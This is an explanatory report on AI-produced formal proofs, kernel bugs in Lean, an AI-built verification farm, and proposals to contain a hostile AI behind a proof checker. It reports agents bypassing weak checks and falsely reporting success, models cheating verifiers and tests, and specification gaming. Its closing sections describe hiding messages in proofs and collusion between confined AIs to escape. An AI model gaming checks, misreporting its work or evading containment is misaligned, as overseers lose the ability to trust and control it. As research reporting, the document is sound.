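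A later attempt led to con-leche, a checker written in Lean with a machine-checked proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof interprets Lean's types as sets and shows that whatever con-leche accepts is true of those sets. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

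The consistency proof still assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The proof also relies on the official Lean kernel, which checked it.

Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, discusses Lean's logic in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), published that October. On Lean's reliability, he cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with additional large sets. Hales finds this somewhat reassuring because it links Lean to foundations that mathematicians already accept. However, the Collatz disproof exploited the program that implements Lean's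 logic, which Werner's result does not cover.

### The software around the kernel

A verified kernel still depends on the compiler that translated it and the *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory and handles basic operations. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed a nonsensical proof with Lean's blue ticks beside it. The mistake was in a runtime function that extracts part of a text, not in the kernel. Ilunga's team came across it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

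To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. De Moura argues that a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to exist in Rust's too. A solver could still search for a different bug in each, just as the Collatz disproof used a different bug in each of two kernels. That would be harder, because the solver would have to trigger both bugs through a data file that contains no code to run.

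Since version 4.35.0, released in October, Lean has included nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A single command checks a proof with all four and with a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory.

The main difficulty now is size. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million, and another repository has over 50 million. De Moura says the current method of exporting proofs to outside checkers does not scale to projects this large. The developers are working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

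## The Riemann hypothesis proof: accepted before it was understood

Less than four months after the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians had to decide whether to trust Lean on a far more important result. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and released the proof on 20 November 2026. It was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and no paper explained it. The next day, the communities that develop Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. It is the largest and most prominent AI result so far that people have accepted mainly because checkers accepted it.

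*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the files contain around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge admitted to not having mastered large parts of the argument. Alpöge also wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called the figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

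Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for some complex numbers s is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and which mathematicians extend to every other complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) calls an equivalent statement about counting primes the easiest version to understand. If each whole number x had a chance of 1/ln x of being prime, there would be about 78,630 primes below a million. There are 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. The hypothesis limits this error to roughly the square root of the range, which here is 1,000.

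### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out how to judge such a claim on 12 November, eight days before the release. On the Xena blog, Buzzard listed four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

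*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) answers all four of Buzzard's questions in the proof's favour. Buzzard had published the questions first, so nobody could have chosen them to suit this proof.

### The statement

Formal statements can go wrong in small ways. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number.

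For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities used a definition that was already in Mathlib and takes two lines. It states that a complex number s has real part ½ whenever it meets three conditions:

- The zeta function is zero at s.
- s is not a negative even number.
- s is not 1.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the effect of removing a condition. Without the second condition, the statement is false, because the zeta function is zero at −2. The third condition is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 at 1. Since this isn't zero, the condition makes no difference. If the construction had given 0, omitting the condition would have made the statement trivially false. David Loeffler's first announced version omitted it, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg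 pointed out the problem.

Loeffler and Michael Stoll described the formal statement in a 2025 journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before the proof existed. Mathlib's developers had added an earlier version "just for fun", according to their note on the change, *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*. Alpöge therefore could not have worded the statement to fit the proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.

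Leaving out a necessary condition does little harm here, because it makes the statement false and a sound checker rejects every proof. Adding an unnecessary condition is more dangerous. If the definition had also excluded some zeros that Riemann meant to include, the theorem would have been easier to prove and its proof would have been valid. No checker can detect this mistake, so people have to read the definition, which in this case meant reading only three conditions and the Mathlib definitions behind them.

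### Building the code and comparing the theorem

Compiling a proof with millions of lines takes unusual hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and all of them got the same export file, the plain-data version of the proof that outside checkers read. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the details in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the day of the release. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the copy of Mathlib they used was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. The export file is 61.6 GB, or 7.7 GB compressed.

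A successful build doesn't show that the code proves the right theorem, even if the theorem is worded like the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose a file redefined the zeta function as one that always equals 1. The statement would read the same, but it would be trivially true because the new function has no zeros.

Lean's comparator tool guards against this. Members of the community wrote a *challenge file*, which imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator checks that every definition the theorem's statement relies on, directly or indirectly, is the same in the challenge file and the submitted proof. It also rejects proofs that use axioms outside a permitted list, since a solver could otherwise assume the result as an axiom. Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

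Comparator has its own conditions, listed in Lean's *Comparator*. The user must control the challenge file and everything it imports, and must not have compiled the suspect code on the same machine beforehand, because that code could have altered the challenge. The checker con-leche has a separate comparison mode, and both tools found that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement.

Critics had found "vacuous" definitions in the middle of the proof, according to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the computer scientist Richard DeMillo's blog. Such definitions could make some of the lemmas worthless on their own, but they don't weaken the final theorem, because its statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and the kernel checks every step that leads to it.

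### Several kernels and one export

The table shows Sutherland's results at 22:05 UTC on 20 November.

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | all compiled files | accepted |
| lean4lean | all compiled files | accepted |
| nanoda | export file | accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | export file | accepted after 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Lean's kernel | export file | still running |

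In these runs, Lean4lean reached its step limit in five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean did not check the proof because they didn't support one of its data types, but a newer version of con-leche supported it. These failures of completeness caused delays but could not have let a false proof through.

The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that the kernel's run on the export had not produced a result by the following morning. The certification did not depend on that run, because the kernel had already accepted all the compiled files, and nanoda, con-leche and con-ron had accepted the export.

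The choice of checkers mattered because parts of the code, like the Collatz disproof, use tactics that skip Lean's usual checks before the kernel. Alpöge's files use Lean 4.33.1, which fixes the bug behind that disproof, but other bugs could have remained. Aaronson wrote on the day of the release that a sufficiently motivated AI "could almost certainly" exploit Lean's remaining flaws to prove something false. He saw no sign of this and bet that the proof would stand. About three hours later, con-leche accepted the export. Because con-leche has a machine-checked consistency proof, this made an undiscovered kernel bug a much less likely explanation for Lean's acceptance of the proof.

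Alessandro Masullo of Stanford had also written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 940 pages long and without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had spent months reviewing it. Ravi Vakil, also of Stanford, posted the draft on the day of Alpöge's release, a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Experts could read Masullo's argument but could not yet say whether it worked, whereas they had accepted Alpöge's proof before they understood it.

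### The generalised hypothesis

Alpöge's code proves five theorems. Two are the Riemann hypothesis, one in Mathlib's wording and one in an equivalent form. The other three concern *Dirichlet L-functions*, which resemble the zeta function but multiply each term 1/nˢ by a weight that depends on the remainder when n is divided by a fixed number. When that number is 4, one such function is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. The generalised Riemann hypothesis is a similar claim about the zeros of all these functions. It implies that primes divide almost evenly between the possible remainders, such as 1 and 3 after division by 4.

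Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities had still certified only the Riemann hypothesis on 26 November. The checkers had accepted the proofs of all five theorems, and the challenge file and con-leche's comparison also covered all five. The difference lies in who wrote the statements. Mathlib defines L-functions, but the three statements about them came with the release, so they had not had years of public scrutiny.

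*The Twenty Lines* also goes through these statements. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. They need this restriction because some L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0. For example, the function that keeps only the odd terms of the zeta sum equals the zeta function multiplied by 1 − 1/2ˢ. That factor is zero at s = 0 and at evenly spaced points directly above and below it.

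Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately checked the proof and published an explanation of why the five statements mean what they should (Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The generalised result therefore seems almost as secure as the original one, though fewer people have examined its wording. Some mathematicians also use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families of functions, which Alpöge has not proved.

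### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers on 6 October, and many people were already treating Lean code as proof that a paper was right. Buzzard counted 290 results with code. In about 38 of these, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

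OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. It said only that the code went with the papers, and Buzzard had the impression that some of the formalisations were unfinished when the company decided to publish. A reader who saw a paper and some code that compiled could easily have assumed that the code verified the paper. Even when the Lean code proves the same theorem as the paper, it may use a different argument, as three researchers found with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

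OpenAI has retracted three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Aaronson wrote in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, while several without one had. That is encouraging, but Buzzard noted that for many of the OpenAI papers nobody had yet worked through the four questions. Neal McBurnett, who has followed the release closely, did download all the formal proofs and check that they were internally consistent (McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*). That check can be automated, but comparing hundreds of formal statements with the papers requires knowledge of both Lean and the relevant mathematics, and few people know both.

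### Whether a proof must be understood

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to the whole approach. Almost fifty years earlier, they and Alan Perlis argued that a proof becomes convincing through a social process, in which mathematicians criticise it, absorb it and connect it with what they already know. On this view, a proof that no one reads misses the process that gives proofs their value. DeMillo and Lipton call OpenAI's papers "dead logical artifacts" and warn that such papers will use up the limited attention of the people who could find the valuable ones. They wrote about the October release, but DeMillo soon connected the argument with the Riemann proof, in Number 10's *AI Proof Automation* (2026).

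In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make a similar objection to Alpöge's proof. A traditional proof lets a mathematician see that a theorem is true, at least in principle, without taking anyone's word for it. Benjamin Friedman had already made this point about OpenAI's papers in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this belief as an appeal to authority.

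Friedman illustrates the difference with the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a third point soon sees why there can't be one. A Lean certificate would establish the same fact without giving that insight.

One reply is that Lean exists to separate checking a proof from understanding it. The astronomer Angela Collier had joked online that she had solved the Riemann hypothesis with a 250,000-page proof that nobody could check. sunshowers (2026) answered in *When science communicators spread misinformation* that people can check Alpöge's proof whether or not they understand it. If Lean's logic is sound and the program implements it correctly, the theorem follows from the axioms. Anyone with about 50 GB of memory can run con-leche on the export.

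This answers the objection about trust better than De Toffoli and Duede allow. Few mathematicians could have checked a traditional proof of this size either, and most would have relied on a handful of referees. The certification was also a kind of social process, since dozens of people rebuilt the code and specialists reviewed the definitions. But they examined the statement and the tools, and learned almost nothing about why the hypothesis is true.

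Both sides acknowledge that gap. Buzzard said after the certification that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", and Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them and put the Riemann proof last. Tao had argued in a lecture that summer that mathematicians should give less credit for proving a result first and more for explaining it, refereeing it and finding its "right proof".

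How much the gap matters depends on what someone wants from the theorem. Hales cares most about the reliability of mathematics as a support for science, and for that purpose the certificate is enough. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only this assumption are now theorems, whether or not their authors know how Alpöge's proof works.

Volunteers have already used the theorem in this way. Mathematicians had long known that the hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which states that the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). The volunteers joined Alpöge's code to an existing Lean proof of the connection, and the combined proof of the inequality passed comparator without anyone needing to understand the 17 million lines.

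To extend the method to other problems, however, such as proving the hypothesis for a broader family of functions, a mathematician has to know which properties of the zeta function the argument uses and where it would fail, and the certificate doesn't show this.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

People began to work out the ideas almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lays out the argument in 14 parts. Most of the difficulty lies in showing that a weighted count of primes, over certain long ranges, never exceeds its expected value by much more than a square root. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above ½, the count would eventually break this limit, so there can be no such zero. By a symmetry of the function, any zero with real part below ½ would imply another with real part above ½, so those are ruled out too.

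The last two steps use well-understood methods, and Lean has checked them separately, assuming the limit on the primes. The limit itself is much harder to explain. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of traditional number theory. The guide reduces the limit to 13 simpler hypotheses but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter version of the Lean proof in two editions. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and the more readable one has about 300,000. Rubinstein ran comparator on the compact edition, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it.

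The wording of the five statements is unchanged, but the new version uses a later release of Mathlib, in which some of the underlying definitions have changed. Sutherland noted that nobody had formally checked that the two sets of statements are equivalent. A real difference is unlikely, but a reader who compared only the text of the statements would miss it.

### Why this was a favourable case

The certification took a day because people had finished the hardest part of the specification years earlier. They had written a short statement for their own reasons and discussed a possible flaw in it, and specialists had reviewed it before any AI could prove it. The certification also had to establish only that the statement is true, so Claude could not choose among acceptable answers. Nobody had to act on the result before the checks finished.

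The statements of other theorems take far more reading to check. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups on the list.

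In Buzzard's view, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that its system proved it. If a faulty definition left one of the real groups off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof should fail. But this argument only covers mistakes that make a statement false. When AI writes both the definitions and the proof, a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove would go unnoticed unless somebody read the definitions.

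The risk is greater when the solver has to define part of what its answer means. Comparator allows a challenge to leave a definition blank, and its documentation gives an example with the Riemann hypothesis. The solver must supply a statement P, intended to be "true" or "false", and a proof that P is equivalent to the hypothesis. But a solver can define P as the hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Every kernel would accept this proof, so Lean's developers require a further check of such answers, possibly by a person.

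## AI agents that build verified checkers

Six kernels accepted the shorter version of the Riemann proof, but most program verifiers rely on a single solver. Verus, for example, translates a Rust program and its specification into logical formulas, called *queries*, and sends them to the SMT solver z3. It accepts the program if z3 answers "unsatisfiable" to every query, which means that no run of the program can violate the specification. Verus takes these answers without certificates, so a bug in z3 or in the translation could make it accept a faulty program.

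Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet used AI agents to reduce this dependence on z3. The agents wrote every definition, proof and line of code in the system, which Philipp calls a verification farm. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. The farm accepts a solver's answer only if a verified checker accepts a certificate for it.

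The design assumes that any agent may make mistakes or try to pass the checks dishonestly, as an earlier project gave reason to expect. Agents in that project wrote security software in the language Ada/SPARK, and a verifier proved 49,280 conditions about it. But when the checks were weak, an agent tried to bypass them and reported success, according to *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026).

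### One specification and two checkers

For each kind of certificate, agents write a specification in Isabelle and prove that a checker following its rules is sound. Isabelle then generates a *reference checker* from these definitions. Other agents write a faster checker in Rust and use Verus to prove it correct against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. For most formats, a false certificate would therefore have to get past two checkers with separate code and proofs. Queries about fixed-width binary numbers and floating-point arithmetic have only one checker.

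The two checkers aren't fully independent, because the agents that write the Rust version read the Isabelle version first. Nobody has proved that the two copies of the specification match, but agents compare them by reviewing both copies and running both checkers on the same inputs.

Once a person and several reviewing agents have approved a specification, the farm freezes it. Implementation agents can report problems with the specification, but the farm's software blocks them from changing it. Each finished program comes with a *trust manifest*, which lists everything users still have to trust and why. A tool raises an error if the code contains an unproved assumption that the manifest omits. A separate agent then rebuilds and retests the program from scratch, because an agent's evidence about its own work doesn't count.

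### Certificates for SMT and answer-set solvers

For SAT, the farm uses the LRAT format. SMT has no standard format, so agents extended z3 to write certificates of their own design. Suppose a query asserts that a equals b, that a has property p, and that b doesn't. The certificate lists these three assumptions, then adds the fact that equal things have the same properties. A few propositional steps then derive the empty clause, for a total of eight steps. For arithmetic, the certificate supplies a multiplier for each inequality, as in linear programming. If z3 can't justify a step, it leaves a marked gap, and the checker rejects any proof that depends on it.

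The farm also covers *answer-set programming*, in which a user writes rules and a solver looks for a set of facts that the rules support without circular reasoning. The rules "a if b" and "b if a" alone don't support a or b, because each depends only on the other. Security researchers use such programs to search for attacks on protocols. As with SAT, a solution needs no certificate, but the claims "no answer set exists" and "this answer set is optimal" each need one. Agents modified the solver clingo to produce these certificates, which makes it about 16% slower.

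### Checking the verifier's own solver

The Rust checkers are verified with Verus, which relies on z3, one of the solvers they are meant to check. The agents therefore collected every query that Verus sent to z3 while verifying the checkers, and ran the farm's checkers on z3's certificates. The reference checkers keep this from being circular because they rely on Isabelle instead of Verus and z3. The agents also applied translation validation to the last stage of Verus's translation by recomputing each query and comparing it with the one z3 received.

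| Code that Verus verified | Queries | Verus's own time (seconds) | Certification and validation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-set checker | 1,944 | 75 | 545 |
| SMT checker | 1,394 | 1,291 | 743 |
| LRAT checker | 195 | 18 | 32 |
| 17 example programs | 193 | 21 | 26 |
| Total | 3,726 | 1,405 | 1,345 |

All 3,726 queries passed. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the single checker for binary numbers accepted the other 16. Certification and validation took about 22 minutes in total, roughly as long as Verus's own work, but the ratio varied widely. For the answer-set checker, they took seven times as long.

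In a separate test, Philipp ran clingo 16,015 times on about 3,400 answer-set programs. In 322 runs, clingo didn't write a proof because the certificate format didn't support the chosen options. Another 31 runs produced no valid proof. Both checkers accepted the proofs from the remaining 15,662 runs.

The verified LRAT checker was as fast as lrat-trim, the fastest unverified checker in the comparison, and with eight threads it took 38% of lrat-trim's time. It was about eight times faster than cake_lpr. However, it relies on the Rust compiler, while cake_lpr's proof covers its machine code.

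These tests show that the certificate format works for the code it was designed around, but they are weak evidence about Verus programs in general. The farm's own three checkers account for 95% of the queries. Nine of the 17 example programs came from a Verus tutorial by Philipp, and an agent wrote the other eight to explore Verus's features before designing the format. All the timings come from one laptop that was running other work at the time.

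Nearly all the agents ran the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the rest ran other Claude models. An agent reviewing a specification may therefore miss the same mistake as the agent that wrote it. This matters less for proofs, because different kernels and solvers check them. Philipp suggests using a model from a different family for one agent in each pair.

### What users still have to trust

The agents wrote about 44,700 lines of Isabelle and 87,200 lines of Rust for the checkers. A person has to review about 5,100 lines, half of them Isabelle specifications and half the Rust copies. But the trusted base also contains code that nobody has read, including most of the programs that read input files. Second implementations or systematic tests check these programs. The manifest lists the programs along with Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the code that prints verdicts, the tools that enforce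 the farm's rules and the early stages of Verus's translation.

Philipp knows of three bugs in those early stages that let Verus accept a false statement. Each can make Verus send z3 an unsatisfiable query for a false statement, so z3's certificate is valid and the farm certifies the query. The farm's own checkers don't use the features with these bugs.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) avoids Z3 by translating Rust programs into Lean. Agents write the proofs in Lean, which checks each one again in a clean copy of the project. Users still have to trust the translation into Lean.

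### Defects in established tools

Comparing the verified checkers with existing tools exposed bugs in three widely used proof checkers, each of which accepted a proof of a satisfiable formula:

- lrat-check, which comes with DRAT-trim, accepted a proof that stated the empty clause without giving any reason for it.
- lrat-trim 0.2.0 treated the clause "x or not x", which is always true, as if it forced a value.
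- DRAT-trim read 010 as an octal number, in which it means 8. A formula that required variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false then looked like a contradiction if the file wrote 10 as 010.

Several solvers wrongly answered "unsatisfiable". For one query, z3 reported that no set contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all these conditions. The solver clasp, part of clingo, found no answer set for a program that has two, and the same bug made it report a wrong optimum for another program. Boolector and an older version of Bitwuzla, both solvers for fixed-width binary numbers, also gave wrong answers.

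Philipp reported the defects in z3, clasp and the three proof checkers on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's developers had fixed both of its bugs, and z3's developers had closed three reports, two of them with a fix. DRAT-trim's maintainers hadn't yet replied, although somebody had already reported the bug in lrat-check and proposed a correction.

Another defect was in Sundance, a new SMT solver that supplies proofs. Input files for SMT solvers can add a condition and later withdraw it. One test file added x = 1, withdrew it, and then added x = 2, so the correct answer was "satisfiable". Sundance ignored the withdrawal, answered "unsatisfiable" and proved that x can't be both 1 and 2. The farm's verified LRAT checker accepted the proof.

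This kind of defect matters most because the checker worked correctly. A sound checker would have rejected the false proofs that the three faulty checkers accepted, and requiring a certificate would have exposed z3's wrong answer. But Sundance's proof was valid, so other sound proof checkers would have accepted it too. To catch the error, a checker must itself read the original problem and confirm that the proof uses only conditions still in force. The farm's SMT checkers do this, and Necula and Lee's host recomputed the verification condition for the same reason.

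### What the agents' own tests missed

To validate Verus's translation, the agents had to define exactly what statements in one of its internal languages mean. The definition went through six reviews by agents that could not see one another's output, and it failed four, although the validator reported complete success every time. In the fourth, the reviewer produced a file containing a false claim that the farm marked as both validated and certified. The error arose because two trusted programs split the same text into symbols differently. After fixing this, the agents compared the two programs on two million random or altered inputs and found no disagreement.

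Another reviewer deliberately introduced 18 errors into the program that reads queries about binary and floating-point numbers. The original tests missed 15, including three that could have led to false acceptances. One of those three swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which now catch all 18 errors.

The soundness proof of the LRAT checker also had a gap, because it covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. A deliberately altered version that printed "verified" for every proof it rejected still passed verification. The agents extended the proof to cover the choice of message. In another case, an agent discovered that one of its own tests had compared no files because the file names were wrong.

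Philipp can't tell whether such failures were honest mistakes or attempts to pass the checks without doing the work. The verified checkers withstood a final round of deliberate attacks on the farm, but some of the rules and tools around them failed.

### How often AI systems cheat program verifiers

A model can cheat a verifier by adding as an assumption what it should have proved, or by changing the specification. Most recent studies block both methods and count the attempts. Philipp cites AutoVerus, a system whose filters rejected 12% of proof candidates as unsafe.

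In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 43 software projects in Lean with 2,705 specifications. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to write both the code and the proofs, it left about 13% of the specifications unproved. The grader had rejected 14% of those, or about 2% of all specifications, as cheating. This figure may overstate deception. Across all the models tested, the check for forbidden assumptions rejected 368 results, mostly because the proof used Lean's compiler instead of its kernel for a calculation. This is a legitimate feature of Lean, but it adds the compiler to the trusted base.

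Strong models can often succeed without shortcuts. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 94% of 849 proof tasks taken from real Rust systems, and a separate tool checked that it hadn't altered the tasks.

Cheating against ordinary tests can be far more common. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of programming tasks whose tests contradicted the description. No honest solution could pass those tests, so the figure isn't comparable with the rates for verifiers.

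Some false successes result from faults in the verifier. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that had passed only because of a bug in the software around Lean's kernel. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

### Flaws that the specification permits

A model can also pass a verifier without breaking any rule if the specification requires too little. Tan (2026) trained a model to write verified programs in the language Dafny in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Its average score on new tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But one task required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program always returned 0. In another, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the program called it.

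Tan examined only five tasks in this way, so how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts is unknown. An AI filter then kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a larger collection, those whose specifications it judged faithful and non-trivial. A second training run, on these tasks, peaked at 24.7%, though the tasks were also harder than the first set.

Other studies measured how often specifications are faulty. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) found specifications that were too weak in about 9% of a sample of successful solutions, and poorly translated specifications in another 15%. In *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026), an AI system translated descriptions of distributed systems into Verus. Of 13,608 translated problems judged provable, 1,235, or about 9%, passed with an empty proof. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) reports that an AI system produced correctness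 proofs for 72 of 103 correct programs and for 5 of 103 programs labelled incorrect.

Checking specifications by machine finds only some of these faults. While building their test, Ye, Lou and colleagues asked agents to prove that its specifications were wrong, which led them to find 38 faulty ones. Like Buzzard's argument about Axiom's theorem, this method can't detect a specification that requires too little.

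In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an AI model to repair real software. It produced a verified program in 88.1% of attempts, but only 72.5% of its repairs passed the projects' hidden tests. The verified program modelled the required behaviour and was separate from the repair, so its proof didn't cover the repair.

A verified program can give correct answers but still need too much time or memory to be useful. In *AxDafny* (2026), the verified programs that failed the original tests did so because they ran out of time or memory. In one of the Vero projects, agents replaced a standard 409-line algorithm with a simpler one that tries every possible arrangement. The new algorithm satisfies every specification but would be far too slow for practical use.

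Philipp makes the same point about the farm's own LRAT checker. Its specification requires only soundness, so a version designed to reject certain valid proofs would still meet it and could pass every mechanical check in the farm. To prevent this, a person would have to read the specification and notice that it doesn't require completeness.

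## Proposals to accept only checked outputs from a stronger AI

No one has to trust the agents that built Philipp's farm, but a person could still review the specifications they worked from. Since 2010, several researchers have proposed the same rule for an AI far more intelligent than its users and possibly hostile to them. People would use an output only after a trusted checker had accepted it.

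### A genie behind a filter

Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, imagined a genie more intelligent than all human scientists combined that wants to destroy civilisation. The genie sits in a bottle and can send messages only through a filter. Its owner can destroy it or release it into another world, from which it can't affect this one, and the genie wants release more than anything else. The owner can also summon new genies at will.

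The owner asks for something a program can check, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and sets the filter to pass only valid proofs. A valid proof can still do harm, because any provable theorem has many proofs and the genie can choose among them. Suppose a long proof contains 1,000 pairs of steps that could come in either order. The genie can use the order of each pair to encode one binary digit, which gives it enough digits for a message of about 125 letters, and the checker accepts the proof whichever orders the genie chooses. Christiano feared that the genie would hide a threat or a manipulation in a proof this way. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also contain a destructive AI.

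Christiano's remedy was to have the filter report only whether a valid proof had arrived, always after the same delay, so that the timing carries no information. The owner can then reconstruct a proof from yes-or-no answers, first asking one genie for a proof of length 1, a new genie for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. If proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, the owner next asks whether a proof of that length begins with 0. Further questions fix one digit at a time, much as a checker for SAT fixes one variable at a time. The owner ends up with the first of the shortest proofs in numerical order, which no genie has picked. If the shortest valid proofs are 0110, 1010 and 1101, the owner gets 0110.

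That proof may still be dangerous if most valid answers are dangerous. Christiano gives the example of a cure for cancer, where almost all the cures that meet the owner's conditions might also wipe out humanity. But the genie cannot influence which one the owner gets.

A genie can't cause a false "yes", because the filter requires a valid proof, but it can cause a false "no" by withholding one. Christiano expected each genie to supply a proof whenever it could, because the owner destroys every genie that fails to do so.

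The scheme fails if all the genies hold back every proof except those with a hidden message that would help a later genie escape, because the search then ends at the first proof with such a message. The genies don't need to communicate, because each can work out that others in the same position will reason the same way. Christiano first replied that no genie would accept destruction for another's benefit. One reader suggested that genies might commit to cooperating before they knew which of them would gain or lose. Another pointed out that a genie in control of the world might find a way to undo its punishment. Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

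The scheme also requires an AI that reliably puts one simple goal above all others. Christiano argued that such an AI is much easier to build than one that shares human values, but building it would already solve part of the problem that the filter was supposed to avoid.

### An oracle that only proves theorems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, explored a stricter version in a dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob looks for ways it could still do harm. If the AI is sealed in a chamber on the Moon with only a radio link, it can manipulate the people who read its answers. If it may only say which of two policies is better, it can choose the one more likely to lead to another hostile AI.

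Alice ends with an AI that uses the standard axioms of set theory to try to prove theorems people have chosen in advance. A checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the checker, so nobody sees the proof.

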